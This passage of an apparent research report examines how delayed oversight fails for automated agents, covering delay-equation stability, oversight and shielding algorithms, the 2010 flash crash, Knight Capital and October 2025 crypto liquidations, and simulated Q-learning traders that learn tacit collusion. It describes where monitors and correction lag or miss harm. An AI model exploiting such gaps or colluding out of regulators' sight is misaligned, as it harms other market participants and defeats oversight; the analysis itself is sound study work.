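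Two booksellers on Amazon provided a harmless example of unattended growth in April 2011, when both were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) describes how one seller, profnath, set its price at 99.83 per cent of the other's, while the other, bordeebook, charged 127 per cent of profnath's. Each rule is sensible if the rival's price stays fixed. The first slightly undercuts a competitor, and the second would suit a seller who has no copy in stock and plans to buy the competitor's if an order comes in.

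The biologist Michael Eisen, whose blog post Adweek quoted, watched profnath reset its price once a day and bordeebook set its own some hours later at 1.270589 times profnath's. The two rules formed a loop that raised the price by a factor of 1.268 a day. That doubles the price about every three days and would take it from $100 to the eventual peak in 52 days. At that growth rate, the mean detection time must be below 4.2 days to satisfy the formula.

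Nobody at either firm seems to have checked the prices for weeks. In the AI Incident Database's copy of Eisen's post, the price peaks at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price drops to $106.23 and bordeebook's follows to $134.97. Anderson noted that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April, which suggests that whoever corrected it had left the pricing rules running. The loop did little damage because any customer could decline to pay. The savers in the opening example did not have that choice, because their brokers sold for them under standing instructions.

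### Late correction that makes things worse

So far correction has meant stopping the agent. Often it is gentler than that: somebody measures how far a quantity has strayed from its target and pushes it back in proportion. The simplest equation for this is

x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ),

where x is the deviation, k the strength of the push and τ the delay. Without a delay, the deviation shrinks smoothly to zero. With one, the push continues after the quantity has returned to its target, because the latest reading still shows the old deviation, and the quantity overshoots on the other side.

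At the boundary between stability and instability, the swings neither grow nor fade. A steady sine wave solves the equation when the delay is exactly a quarter of its cycle, which happens when kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings fade below that value and grow above it. If k is 0.1 per minute, the limit is a delay of 15.7 minutes, and delays shorter than 3.7 minutes cause no overshoot. With a delay of 20 minutes, each cycle lasts about 75 minutes and the swings nearly double in size from one cycle to the next. Halving k makes the system stable again, but the deviation then takes longer to correct.

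If the deviation also grows by itself, as harm did above, the equation gains a term g·x(t) and the longest tolerable delay gets shorter. For a deviation that doubles every 10 minutes, the limit at k = 0.1 falls from 15.7 minutes to 11.2. A smaller k raises the limit, but k has to stay above g to counter the growth, so the limit can never exceed 1/g, the same 14.4 minutes as before. A controller with a good model of the system can tolerate longer delays than one that merely reacts to old readings, because it can use those readings to predict the present state.

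Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studied what happens when the agents being corrected respond to the correction. In his model, some members of a population behave in a "radical" way that brings larger rewards but risks punishment. An institution punishes them with a probability that depends on how common the behaviour was some time ago. Near the point where gains and punishments balance, the model reduces to the delay equation above. In that equation, k is larger when punishment is harsher, when the institution responds more abruptly and when the population is more evenly mixed, so a harsh, abrupt institution has to respond sooner to keep the population stable. Itkin also proved that past the critical delay the swings settle at a limited size instead of growing for ever as they do in the simple equation.

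He then simulated 240 agents on a network of six communities for 500 steps, with 50 runs for each setting. At every step, each agent chose to be loyal, moderate or radical, and the institution based its punishments on an old alarm signal. He compared three kinds of agent. Fixed-policy agents chose at random with constant probabilities. Reactive agents applied a threshold to the current alarm signal and had no memory. Q-learning agents used a simple reinforcement learning method, keeping a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. The table shows the share of runs that Itkin classed as "runaway", meaning that more than 40 per cent of agents were radical at some point in the second half of the run.

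| Delay in steps | Fixed-policy | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents were fully stable with no delay, and most of their collapse happened as the delay rose from two steps to three. According to Itkin, they become radical as soon as the alarm is low. By the time the institution responds, they have all moved together. The alarm then rises, they all retreat, and the cycle repeats. The Q-learning agents are slower to take advantage of each period of low alarm because their estimates still reflect earlier punishments.

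Itkin concluded that reacting to stale signals causes the harm and that learning reduces it. The first claim is well supported. The second is less certain because the Q-learning agents differ from the reactive ones in more than memory. They also explore at random and take their neighbours' behaviour into account, and even with no delay only about 42 per cent of their runs were stable. The exact percentages also depend on the cut-off for counting a run as runaway. At a delay of 20 steps, the reactive agents' runaway rate is 100 per cent with a cut-off of 30 per cent radical and 64 per cent with a cut-off of 50 per cent. The ranking of the three kinds of agent stayed the same across that range of cut-offs and on a denser network.

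The fixed-policy agents are immune only because they ignore the institution altogether, so it could not correct them either.

More gradual responses reduced runaways. With Q-learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the runaway rate rose from 16 per cent under the most gradual response to 64 per cent under the most abrupt. Itkin also tried a regulator that learned how hard to punish, using the same delayed information as the rest of the institution. It cut runaways from 32 to 20 per cent and increased smaller oscillations from 32 to 40 per cent, but with 50 runs the drop in runaways could be due to chance.

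In a control system run by an AI agent, delay has several sources. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, add up the time the agent spends on reasoning, calling tools, switching strategies and revising goals. Each of these delays uses up some of the margin by which the system would otherwise settle down, and so do frequent switching and rapid adaptation. If γ is the rate at which the system settles, τ̄ the largest total delay, β its sensitivity to delay and ν the factor by which one switch can set it back, then the average time between switches must exceed

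ln ν / (γ − βτ̄).

In their simulated example, with neither delay nor adaptation, the formula requires 1.3 seconds between switches, and the system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. A delay that used up half of γ would double the requirement to 2.6 seconds. An agent that always picks whichever strategy currently looks best can therefore destabilise a system that each of its strategies would keep stable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it covers one agent. Eslami and Yu point out that when several agents each control part of the system, none of them can check the condition alone.

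### Guarantees that tolerate delay

Delay does much less damage when the decisions in one round don't affect the next. The standard model of this case is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The agent's regret is the total payoff it loses by not always choosing the best option.

Suppose the result of each choice arrives D rounds late. A sensible algorithm drops a bad option once it has seen enough poor results from it. At that moment at most D results are still on their way, so the delay has caused at most D extra bad choices. If each bad choice adds 0.2 to the regret and D is 50, the delay adds at most 10, whether the agent runs for a thousand rounds or a million. When an adversary can change the payoffs over time, the added regret grows roughly with the square root of the product of D and the number of rounds. This is worse,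 but the added regret per round still shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proves something similar for an agent under supervision. The method is a version of the impact penalties described earlier, but it measures an action's impact by how differently several overseers, which may be weaker AI models, score that action and the baseline. The penalty's weight is again called λ, which here has nothing to do with the detection rate above. After each round the method changes λ according to

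λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ℓ(t) − α),

where ℓ(t) is the loss in that round, between 0 and 1, α the average loss that people are willing to accept and η the step size. A harmful action makes the agent more cautious, and a harmless one lets it relax slightly. If reports of losses arrive up to D rounds late, the average loss over the first t + 1 rounds is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + D + 1] / (t + 1),

where λ₀ is the initial level of caution and λ̄ is a level high enough that the agent always chooses the baseline. Since the delay adds at most D/(t + 1) to the average, it adds at most D to the total. With reports 100 rounds late, that is up to 10 percentage points over the first 1,000 rounds and a tenth of a point over 100,000.

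The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, and nobody has to specify the agent's objective correctly, so it is one of the stronger results in favour of relying on correction rather than specification. But it requires a baseline action that is always harmless, overseers whose scores distinguish every other action from that baseline, and a known maximum delay. Doing nothing may not be a harmless baseline for a trading agent that already holds a short position.

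In one test, a coding agent worked through 300 real software issues, and its most thorough patch for each had a one-half chance of carrying a deliberately planted vulnerability. With the target set at 5 per cent, the method deployed a vulnerable patch in 5.0 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent when the agent was unconstrained. However, the share of issues solved fell from 29.0 to 14.3 per cent, little better than the 12.0 per cent from always taking the baseline patch. In a text-based game with a 5 per cent target for ethical violations, the rate after 100 steps was 6.2 per cent, because the extra term was not yet negligible. In both tests the controller received each loss immediately, so the results provide no evidence on the delay term.

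Both this guarantee and the bandit results assume that the harm from any one round is limited, so a loss can't exceed 1 and doesn't keep growing while the report of it is on its way. The harm that doubles every 10 minutes breaks this assumption, and so does harm that nobody can undo. The paper acknowledges that a method which controls long-run rates is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

### When one mistake is final

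An agent can have a low average loss and still be almost certain to cause irreparable harm. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions, each with a 1 per cent risk of such harm. Its average loss is 0.01, which would meet many targets, but its chance of avoiding harm throughout is 0.99^10,000, or about e^(−100). If the risk per decision falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of decisions, the average loss goes to zero as T grows, but the chance of avoiding harm falls roughly as e^(−√T). To stay safe over the whole run, the agent needs a risk per decision well below 1/T.

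In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set the agent the goal of maximising the product, rather than the sum, of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. The agent can't learn by trial and error alone, because an action it has never tried could be fatal. In each round it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. It never observes how risky its actions were. To learn about situations it has not asked about, it relies on the assumption (called local generalisation) that the mentor's advice from a similar situation is worse than her advice for the present one by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two situations.

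The first theorem shows that if the agent asks in an ever smaller share of rounds, its chance of catastrophe approaches certainty in the worst case, even when the mentor would be perfectly safe. The proof spreads many small risks across the possible situations. For example, suppose an agent faces a million rounds, each with a situation drawn at random from the range 0 to 1, and asks 1,000 questions. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. Local generalisation keeps the average risk of each wrong choice to around 1 in 40,000, but 450,000 such risks leave the agent with about one chance in 77,000 of survival.

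The second theorem gives a positive result under one added condition. The mentor's policy must be simple enough that an ordinary online learner could learn it if mistakes were harmless. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks whenever its situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take, which limits how much harm each mistake can do. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's own, and the share of rounds in which it asks approaches zero.

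Convergence can be very slow. If a single number describes each situation, the excess risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3) and the share of rounds with a question as T^(−1/6), leaving out constants and logarithms. After a million rounds, those are about 1 per cent and 10 per cent. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, the same formulas give 52 per cent and 72 per cent, so the result guarantees little. Most real situations need more than ten numbers.

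The theorem also compares the agent only with its mentor. Plaut and colleagues wrote that people should perhaps avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent can also earn a high reward in a world where its actions permanently change what it can do next, which earlier work had left open. With their algorithm, both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of rounds, and the agent never needs to restart from a safe state.

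Asking for help avoids late correction because the human is consulted before the agent acts. But in the 2024 model, the mentor answers within the same round, and nothing happens while the agent waits. A surgical robot can often pause for an answer, but if a trading agent pauses, the price may move and make the answer out of date.

### Blocking actions with old information

A shield is a program that sits between an agent and the world, lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. Designers compute it in advance by treating the task as a game in which the environment is the agent's opponent. An action is safe if it leaves the agent able to avoid a safety violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield therefore steps in only at the last moment when a violation can still be prevented, and it can easily miss that moment if its information is out of date.

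Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, showed how to compute shields for a known maximum delay. Such a shield uses the last observed state and the agent's actions since then to work out every state the world could now be in, and it allows only actions that are safe in all of them. If a pedestrian can move one metre in half a second and the observation is a second and a half old, she could be anywhere within three metres of her last observed position.

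The team tested the method in a driving simulator, using a driving program they had modified to be reckless. In one scenario, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights, and the team varied how late the shield received information about the other car. With no delay, the shield braked once, continuously, until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it braked earlier and often released the brake again because the worst case it had prepared for did not occur. It prevented a collision in every case they tried. In a second scenario, with pedestrians at a crossing, the car occasionally reached states for which the shield had no safe action, because of rounding in the model. The car still never broke the safety rule.

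The longer the delay, the harder the shield is to compute. For the pedestrian scenario, the computation took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps, and in the worst case the amount of computation grows exponentially with the delay. More delay also leaves fewer states from which the agent can guarantee safety. Cano Córdoba and colleagues define a state's controllability as the longest delay under which the agent can still guarantee safety from that state, and a shield can use this measure to choose among safe replacement actions.

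A state's controllability can differ a great deal from its distance to danger. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) constructed a game with a state that is a fixed number of steps from disaster yet tolerates an arbitrarily long delay. It can do so because the shortest route to disaster may require bad choices by the agent, which the shield can refuse. Distance matters much more when other parties can cause the disaster.

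A shield works whatever the agent's reward is, so it can contain an agent whose objective is poorly specified. But designers still have to list the unsafe states, and anything they leave out is as unprotected as the omitted attributes in the incomplete-proxy theorem. They also need a limit on how fast the rest of the world can change. The pedestrian shield can let the car move only because people on foot have a top speed. In a market, traders can cancel their orders in a fraction of a second, so the worst case after even a short delay is that no buyers are left.

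## Market incidents reconstructed from trading records

Exchanges log every trade, and regulators can demand a firm's emails and code, so investigators can follow a few market incidents almost second by second. Three are especially well documented: the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, the failure of an order-routing program at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, and the crypto liquidations of 10–11 October 2025. The central programs in all three followed rules that people had written in advance. The incidents are therefore good evidence about speed, how trouble spreads between markets, and bad instructions, but they provide very little evidence about whether an agent trained on reward would learn to do harm.

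### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on May 6, 2010, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) quote the report at length in *The Flash Crash*. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, add details from the exchange's record of orders.

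| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The sell program starts, in a market that is already volatile and losing buyers |
| About 2:42 | The E-mini price begins to drop abruptly |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 per cent of the depth at the start of the day. The exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:46 to 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fall from $39.98 to one cent |
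| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini and most shares are near their earlier prices |

The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent between the start of the program and the pause, then rose 6.4 per cent in the next 23 minutes.

A volume target is normally a cautious instruction, because it keeps a large seller to a small share of the trading. It works as long as there are plenty of buyers when volume is heavy. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, and much of it came from people trying to exit their positions. A program set to sell 9% of volume will sell 900 contracts a minute when the market trades 10,000, and 7,200 when it trades 80,000. The program running that day had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or roughly 2,600 a minute.

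The program's own sales also counted towards the volume it was following. Intermediaries often pass a contract on within seconds, so one sale can generate several trades. If each contract sold had led to more than about 11 contracts of trading within the minute (1 divided by 0.09), its own sales alone would have made the program sell faster. Below that figure, the heavy panic trading by others would also have been needed to speed it up.

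The program did not take price into account. A price floor would have slowed it, but would have left the company with some of its shares unhedged on a frightening afternoon.

The exchange's Stop Logic software, rather than a person, stopped the fall. It pauses trading when a chain of automatic stop orders would move the E-mini more than six index points, about half a per cent. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade, and the market then reopened with an auction. The pause began 13 minutes and 28 seconds after the sell program started, and about three and a half minutes after the steep part of the fall began.

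The pause covered only the futures. As the E-mini dropped, arbitrageurs had been buying cheap contracts and selling the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. Many savers had standing orders to sell if a share fell to a certain price, but by then few buyers were left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. More than three minutes after the futures had started to recover, Accenture's shares fell to one cent. Exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades, which undid some of the harm.

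CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, objected to the emphasis on one seller, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of that day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. Those figures are correct, but volume is a poor measure of how much selling a market can absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues separated out traders who built a large position in one direction that day. Between 2:32 and the pause, the sellers among them sold about 34,000 more contracts than the buyers bought. The intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts.

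A better argument against putting all the blame on the program is that the price rose while the program was still selling. It sold its remaining 40,000 contracts after the pause, more than it had sold before, but by then buyers had come back.

### What the fastest traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues used a confidential record of which account was on each side of every trade. From the three days before the crash, they identified 16 accounts that traded constantly without building up large positions, and classed these as high-frequency traders. The 16 accounted for about a third of E-mini volume on those days. On 6 May they bought as the price fell, but together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 of these at whatever price was on offer, and the market dropped further.

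In a working version of the paper, first issued in 2010 and revised in 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". They based their explanation on how these traders take the last few contracts available at each price. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders made 34 per cent of all immediate sales, but 55 per cent of those among the last 100 contracts before the price ticked down. Their share was 15 per cent among the first 100 contracts at the new price. In a calm market, this pattern brings the next price change forward by a few milliseconds. When almost everyone is selling, it uses up the contracts available at each price sooner, and the slower traders who would normally buy lose money and become less willing to stay in the market.

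The 2017 journal version is more reserved. It mainly finds that the fast accounts kept the same trading pattern while prices fell, whereas slower market makers changed theirs. It also states that this comparison doesn't establish cause, because prices and traders' holdings affect each other. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, the four researchers described the fast traders as timing the market, buying just before prices rise and selling just before they fall.

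The two versions are compatible, and the 2017 finding is more troubling. An account that trades on Thursday exactly as it did on Monday can cause more harm because few buyers are left. A monitor checking these 16 accounts for unusual behaviour would have found little.

No one has measured how much the fast traders added to the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues could not estimate how much money these traders cost the market makers, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after the first results came out. Aldrich and colleagues noted that analysts also lack the specifications of the algorithms active that day, so nobody outside the firms can rule out that some had learned parts of their strategy from data.

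Kirilenko and colleagues list several researchers who looked for the cause elsewhere. David Easley and his co-authors found abnormal "toxicity" in the hours before the crash, meaning that intermediaries faced a high risk of trading against better-informed people. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argued that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down, which would have kept buyers in one market from absorbing the selling in the other. The data company Nanex argued that the big seller, Waddell & Reed, only placed orders that waited for a buyer. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the firm's own trading data, found that half its orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best price available.

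### Spoofing, stale prices and the pause

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Navinder Sarao was spoofing from London on the day of the crash. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program ran for over four hours and 25 minutes and changed its orders more than 81,000 times, generally keeping them at least three or four price steps from any buyer. It sold only 81 contracts. The orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the order book before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

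Ten months earlier, Aldrich and colleagues had judged it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. They tested whether order imbalances as far from the current price as his predict later price changes, and found little or no relationship. There are two other reasons to doubt that he triggered it: he withdrew the orders before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash. But Aldrich and colleagues conceded that nobody could rule out afterwards that other algorithms had been monitoring distant orders and left the market because of them. His orders may have made an already nervous market worse, but the evidence that they set off the crash is weak.

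Aldrich and colleagues also questioned whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. As the crash began, reports of trades in the fund that tracks the index started arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required a label marking those trades as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices on their screens, and returned when they could see from the labels which prices were old. The researchers called this idea "preliminary and tenuous", and acknowledged that the pause may have been necessary for the data feed to recover. The pause and the labels came only moments apart in a single crash, so their effects cannot be separated using the trading records.

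### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker involved in about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its routing program, SMARS, sent smaller orders to exchanges until a customer's order was filled. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs how SMARS failed to stop sending orders once customers' orders were filled. Knight consented to the findings without admitting or denying them.

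SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares already traded and stopped when the order was full. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was full. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

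The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending staff automatic emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending small orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled but did not pass this on to SMARS. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, an average of about 1,500 a second.

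Knight's senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring tool, PMON, gave no automatic alarms and did not display the limits that applied, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also fell behind when volume was high. The account where the positions built up held trades from several sources, so it was hard to tell where they came from. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and its technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading.

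In one attempted repair, Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because the old Power Peg code on those servers then began to act on incoming orders too.

Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or around $10 million a minute. Its trades also moved prices for other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half the volume.

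The warning had arrived 89 minutes before the harm began, and people noticed the harm as soon as the market opened. They spent almost all of the next 45 minutes working out what was happening and finding an action that would stop it. A quicker alarm would have helped only if someone had known to disconnect SMARS first and investigate afterwards. A better objective would not have helped, because the program had originally been instructed to stop once the order was filled but had lost the information it needed to do so.

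A hard limit would have helped a great deal. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the account's positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Another Knight trading group already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits.

Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not review the others. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. The rule had been in force for more than a year when SMARS failed.

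### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

A perpetual future is a bet, with no expiry date, on the price of an asset. The trader puts down only part of the bet's value, called margin. As *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains, someone who puts down $1,000 on a $10,000 bet that a price will rise loses all of it if the price falls by about 10 per cent. Somebody else bears any further loss. The exchange therefore runs a liquidation engine, which closes an account's position when the account's margin drops below a set level. It closes a bet on rising prices by selling.

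If prices fall too fast for these sales to cover the losses, and the exchange's reserves are not enough, a second program called auto-deleveraging closes the profitable bets of traders on the other side to cover the losses of the bankrupt ones. According to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026), exchanges do this by rule because they often cannot recover debts later from customers who hold their own assets, and so must restore their solvency immediately.

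The liquidation engine protects the exchange from one account at a time, and its basic instruction does not account for how each sale affects other accounts' margin. Suppose that $10 million of forced selling lowers the price by 0.1 per cent, and that each such drop pushes another $6 million of positions below their limits. The forced sales are then $10 million, $6 million, $3.6 million and so on, for a total of $25 million. The ratio of each round to the one before, here 0.6, is called the branching ratio. If it exceeds 1, each round is larger than the last. Losing nine tenths of the buy orders could make each sale move the price ten times as far, which would raise the ratio in this example from 0.6 to 6.

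On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese imports, and crypto prices fell. The data company Amberdata dates the start of the liquidation cascade to 20:50 UTC and counts $6.93 billion liquidated in the next 40 minutes. Bitcoin dropped from a high of $122,574 that Friday to $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*, and a smaller coin, ATOM, briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on the exchange Binance. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that the bitcoin orders closest to the current price shrank by more than 90 per cent on key exchanges.

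Account owners were best placed to interrupt the chain of liquidations, by adding margin or closing their positions in an orderly way. But FTI Consulting notes that exchanges can liquidate an account before its owner has time to react, and that frozen screens kept some traders from managing their positions or moving money between exchanges.

The next intervention was also automatic. At 21:16, 26 minutes after the start, the exchange Hyperliquid began a burst of auto-deleveraging that lasted about five minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts Hyperliquid's auto-deleveraging total for the day at $2.047 billion and identifies several waves. The first mainly affected smaller coins, and a later, larger one mainly affected ether, solana, bitcoin and XRP.

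Auto-deleveraging cancels one trader's bet against another's, so it does not directly add sell orders to the market. But it can harm careful traders. For example, a trader might own $100,000 of a coin and bet the same amount on its price falling, so that gains on one side cover losses on the other. If the exchange closes the bet halfway through a crash, she keeps what it has earned so far, but nothing offsets her losses from the rest of the fall. She then has a good reason to sell her coins, and selling them pushes the price down further.

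Even the size of the event is uncertain. The estimates in CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* and Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* differ by a factor of almost four.

| Source | Period | Liquidations |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoSlate | 24 hours | $19–20 billion |
| Amberdata | 14 hours | $9.89 billion |
| Coin Metrics | The day | Over $5 billion |

Much of the gap probably comes from which exchanges each source includes. CryptoSlate attributes more than $10 billion of its total to Hyperliquid, while Coin Metrics names Binance, OKX and Bybit as the exchanges with the largest liquidations. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) also gives the higher figure, $19 billion, but takes it from FTI Consulting, so it is not an independent count. Even the lowest total is about 17 times the liquidations on a normal day.

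People in the industry still disagree about the cause. Loke's *What Is October 10th?* reports that the chief executive of OKX blamed marketing campaigns by its competitor Binance for turning an ordinary fall into a catastrophe. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* lists a deliberate attack, excessive leverage and unregulated market makers among the possible causes, and counts at least 1.6 million liquidated accounts.

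Measuring how much the liquidation engines contributed requires records of individual liquidations, which Binance no longer provides. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) therefore inferred forced selling from its effects, such as the fall in the number of open bets. A follow-up, *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), used a log of actual liquidations and reports a branching ratio below 1. This suggests that the engines amplified a sell-off that began elsewhere and would not have sustained it by themselves. The effect could still be large, because at a ratio of 0.9 each dollar of initial forced selling leads to ten dollars of forced selling in total. The log begins in May 2025, so the result rests on this one cascade.

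The same research examined a warning sign that a monitor might have used to raise the alarm beforehand. A system close to a tipping point often takes longer and longer to settle after small disturbances. Prices showed this slowing before five of the seven crypto cascades in the study, but not before the largest, in October 2025. The sign was present before the April 2025 cascade, which also followed a tariff announcement, so its absence in October may not be explained simply by sudden news leaving no time for a build-up.

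## Simulated markets with learning and language-model traders

Researchers build artificial markets to find out what an agent would learn to do if its reward were trading profit. They choose the traders, log every decision and can rerun the same hour with one thing changed. In some of these markets the traders learn from their profits as they trade, while in others they are language models whose policies are frozen.

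### Two traders that learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a market around two traders that use Q-learning, as some of Itkin's simulated agents did. After each round a trader corrects one entry in its table of estimates, where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + ρ × highest Q in the next situation]

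Here α, set at 0.01, is the weight given to the latest result, and ρ, set at 0.95, is how much later rounds count. The trader usually picks the action with the highest entry. It sometimes picks at random to learn about the other actions, but less often as time passes.

In each round, both traders learn what the asset is worth and choose one of 15 order sizes. Each trader's reward is its own profit. "Noise traders" add random orders, a market maker sets the price, and another group of investors responds only to that price. The two traders can't communicate, and each sees only the current value and the previous round's value and price.

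To illustrate what the two traders can gain by cooperating, suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual and every 1,000 shares they buy between them raise the price by $1.

| What the traders do | Shares each buys | Price rise | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

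A cartel would choose the second row. But either member could earn more by buying extra, so economists expect the cartel to collapse unless the other trader can detect and punish cheating.

The simulated traders learned to do both. When there was little random trading, they captured about three quarters of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel and earned about 10 per cent more than competing traders would. (In the example, that is $17,500 each instead of $16,000.) Once the traders' strategies had settled, Dou and colleagues inserted an unexpected order that moved the price against both of them, as a cheat's order would. An order 0.25 per cent the size of a trader's usual order had no effect. When it was 2.5 per cent or more, both traders placed larger orders in the next round, and to a lesser extent in the one after, which cost them both money. When Dou and colleagues removed the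 previous round's price from what the traders could see, the extra profit disappeared.

With a lot of random trading, the price is a poor guide to what the other trader did, and the traders did not react to the inserted orders. They still earned more than competitors would, this time because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a large order earns $110 or loses $90 with equal chance, for an average gain of $10, and a small order always earns $8. A trader starts with correct estimates, gives each new result a weight of 0.1 and ignores later rounds. One loss cuts its estimate for the large order from 10 to 0, so it switches to small orders and stops collecting the results that would correct the mistake. A win raises the estimate to 20, but the trader then keeps placing large orders until losses bring the estimate back down. Underestimates of the large order therefore last longer than overestimates,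 and both traders end up too cautious, trading as a cartel would.

Dou and colleagues call the route in which traders punish cheats "artificial intelligence" and the route through faulty learning "artificial stupidity". Both make the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. In the example, when the traders hold back, the price reflects $6 of the $12 change in value instead of $8. The extra profit comes mainly from the investors who respond only to price in the first case, and mainly from the noise traders in the second.

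The reward is correct from the owners' point of view, since they wanted profit and got more of it. Correction would have to come from a regulator. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein points out that regulators traditionally act on collusion only with evidence of communication or intent. Neither exists here, so correction could be delayed indefinitely.

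It is unclear how likely real traders are to learn this. Strategies took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second, day and night, that is 231 days to nearly 1,600 years. A real market would change long before then, although a firm could train its agents in a simulator first. Both traders also ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues argue that neither owner would want a better algorithm, because rivals would copy it and everybody's extra profit would disappear. This seems too hopeful, because the company boards in Critch's story also preferred that nobody move first, yet each of them did move. Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept.

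### Learning to move the price

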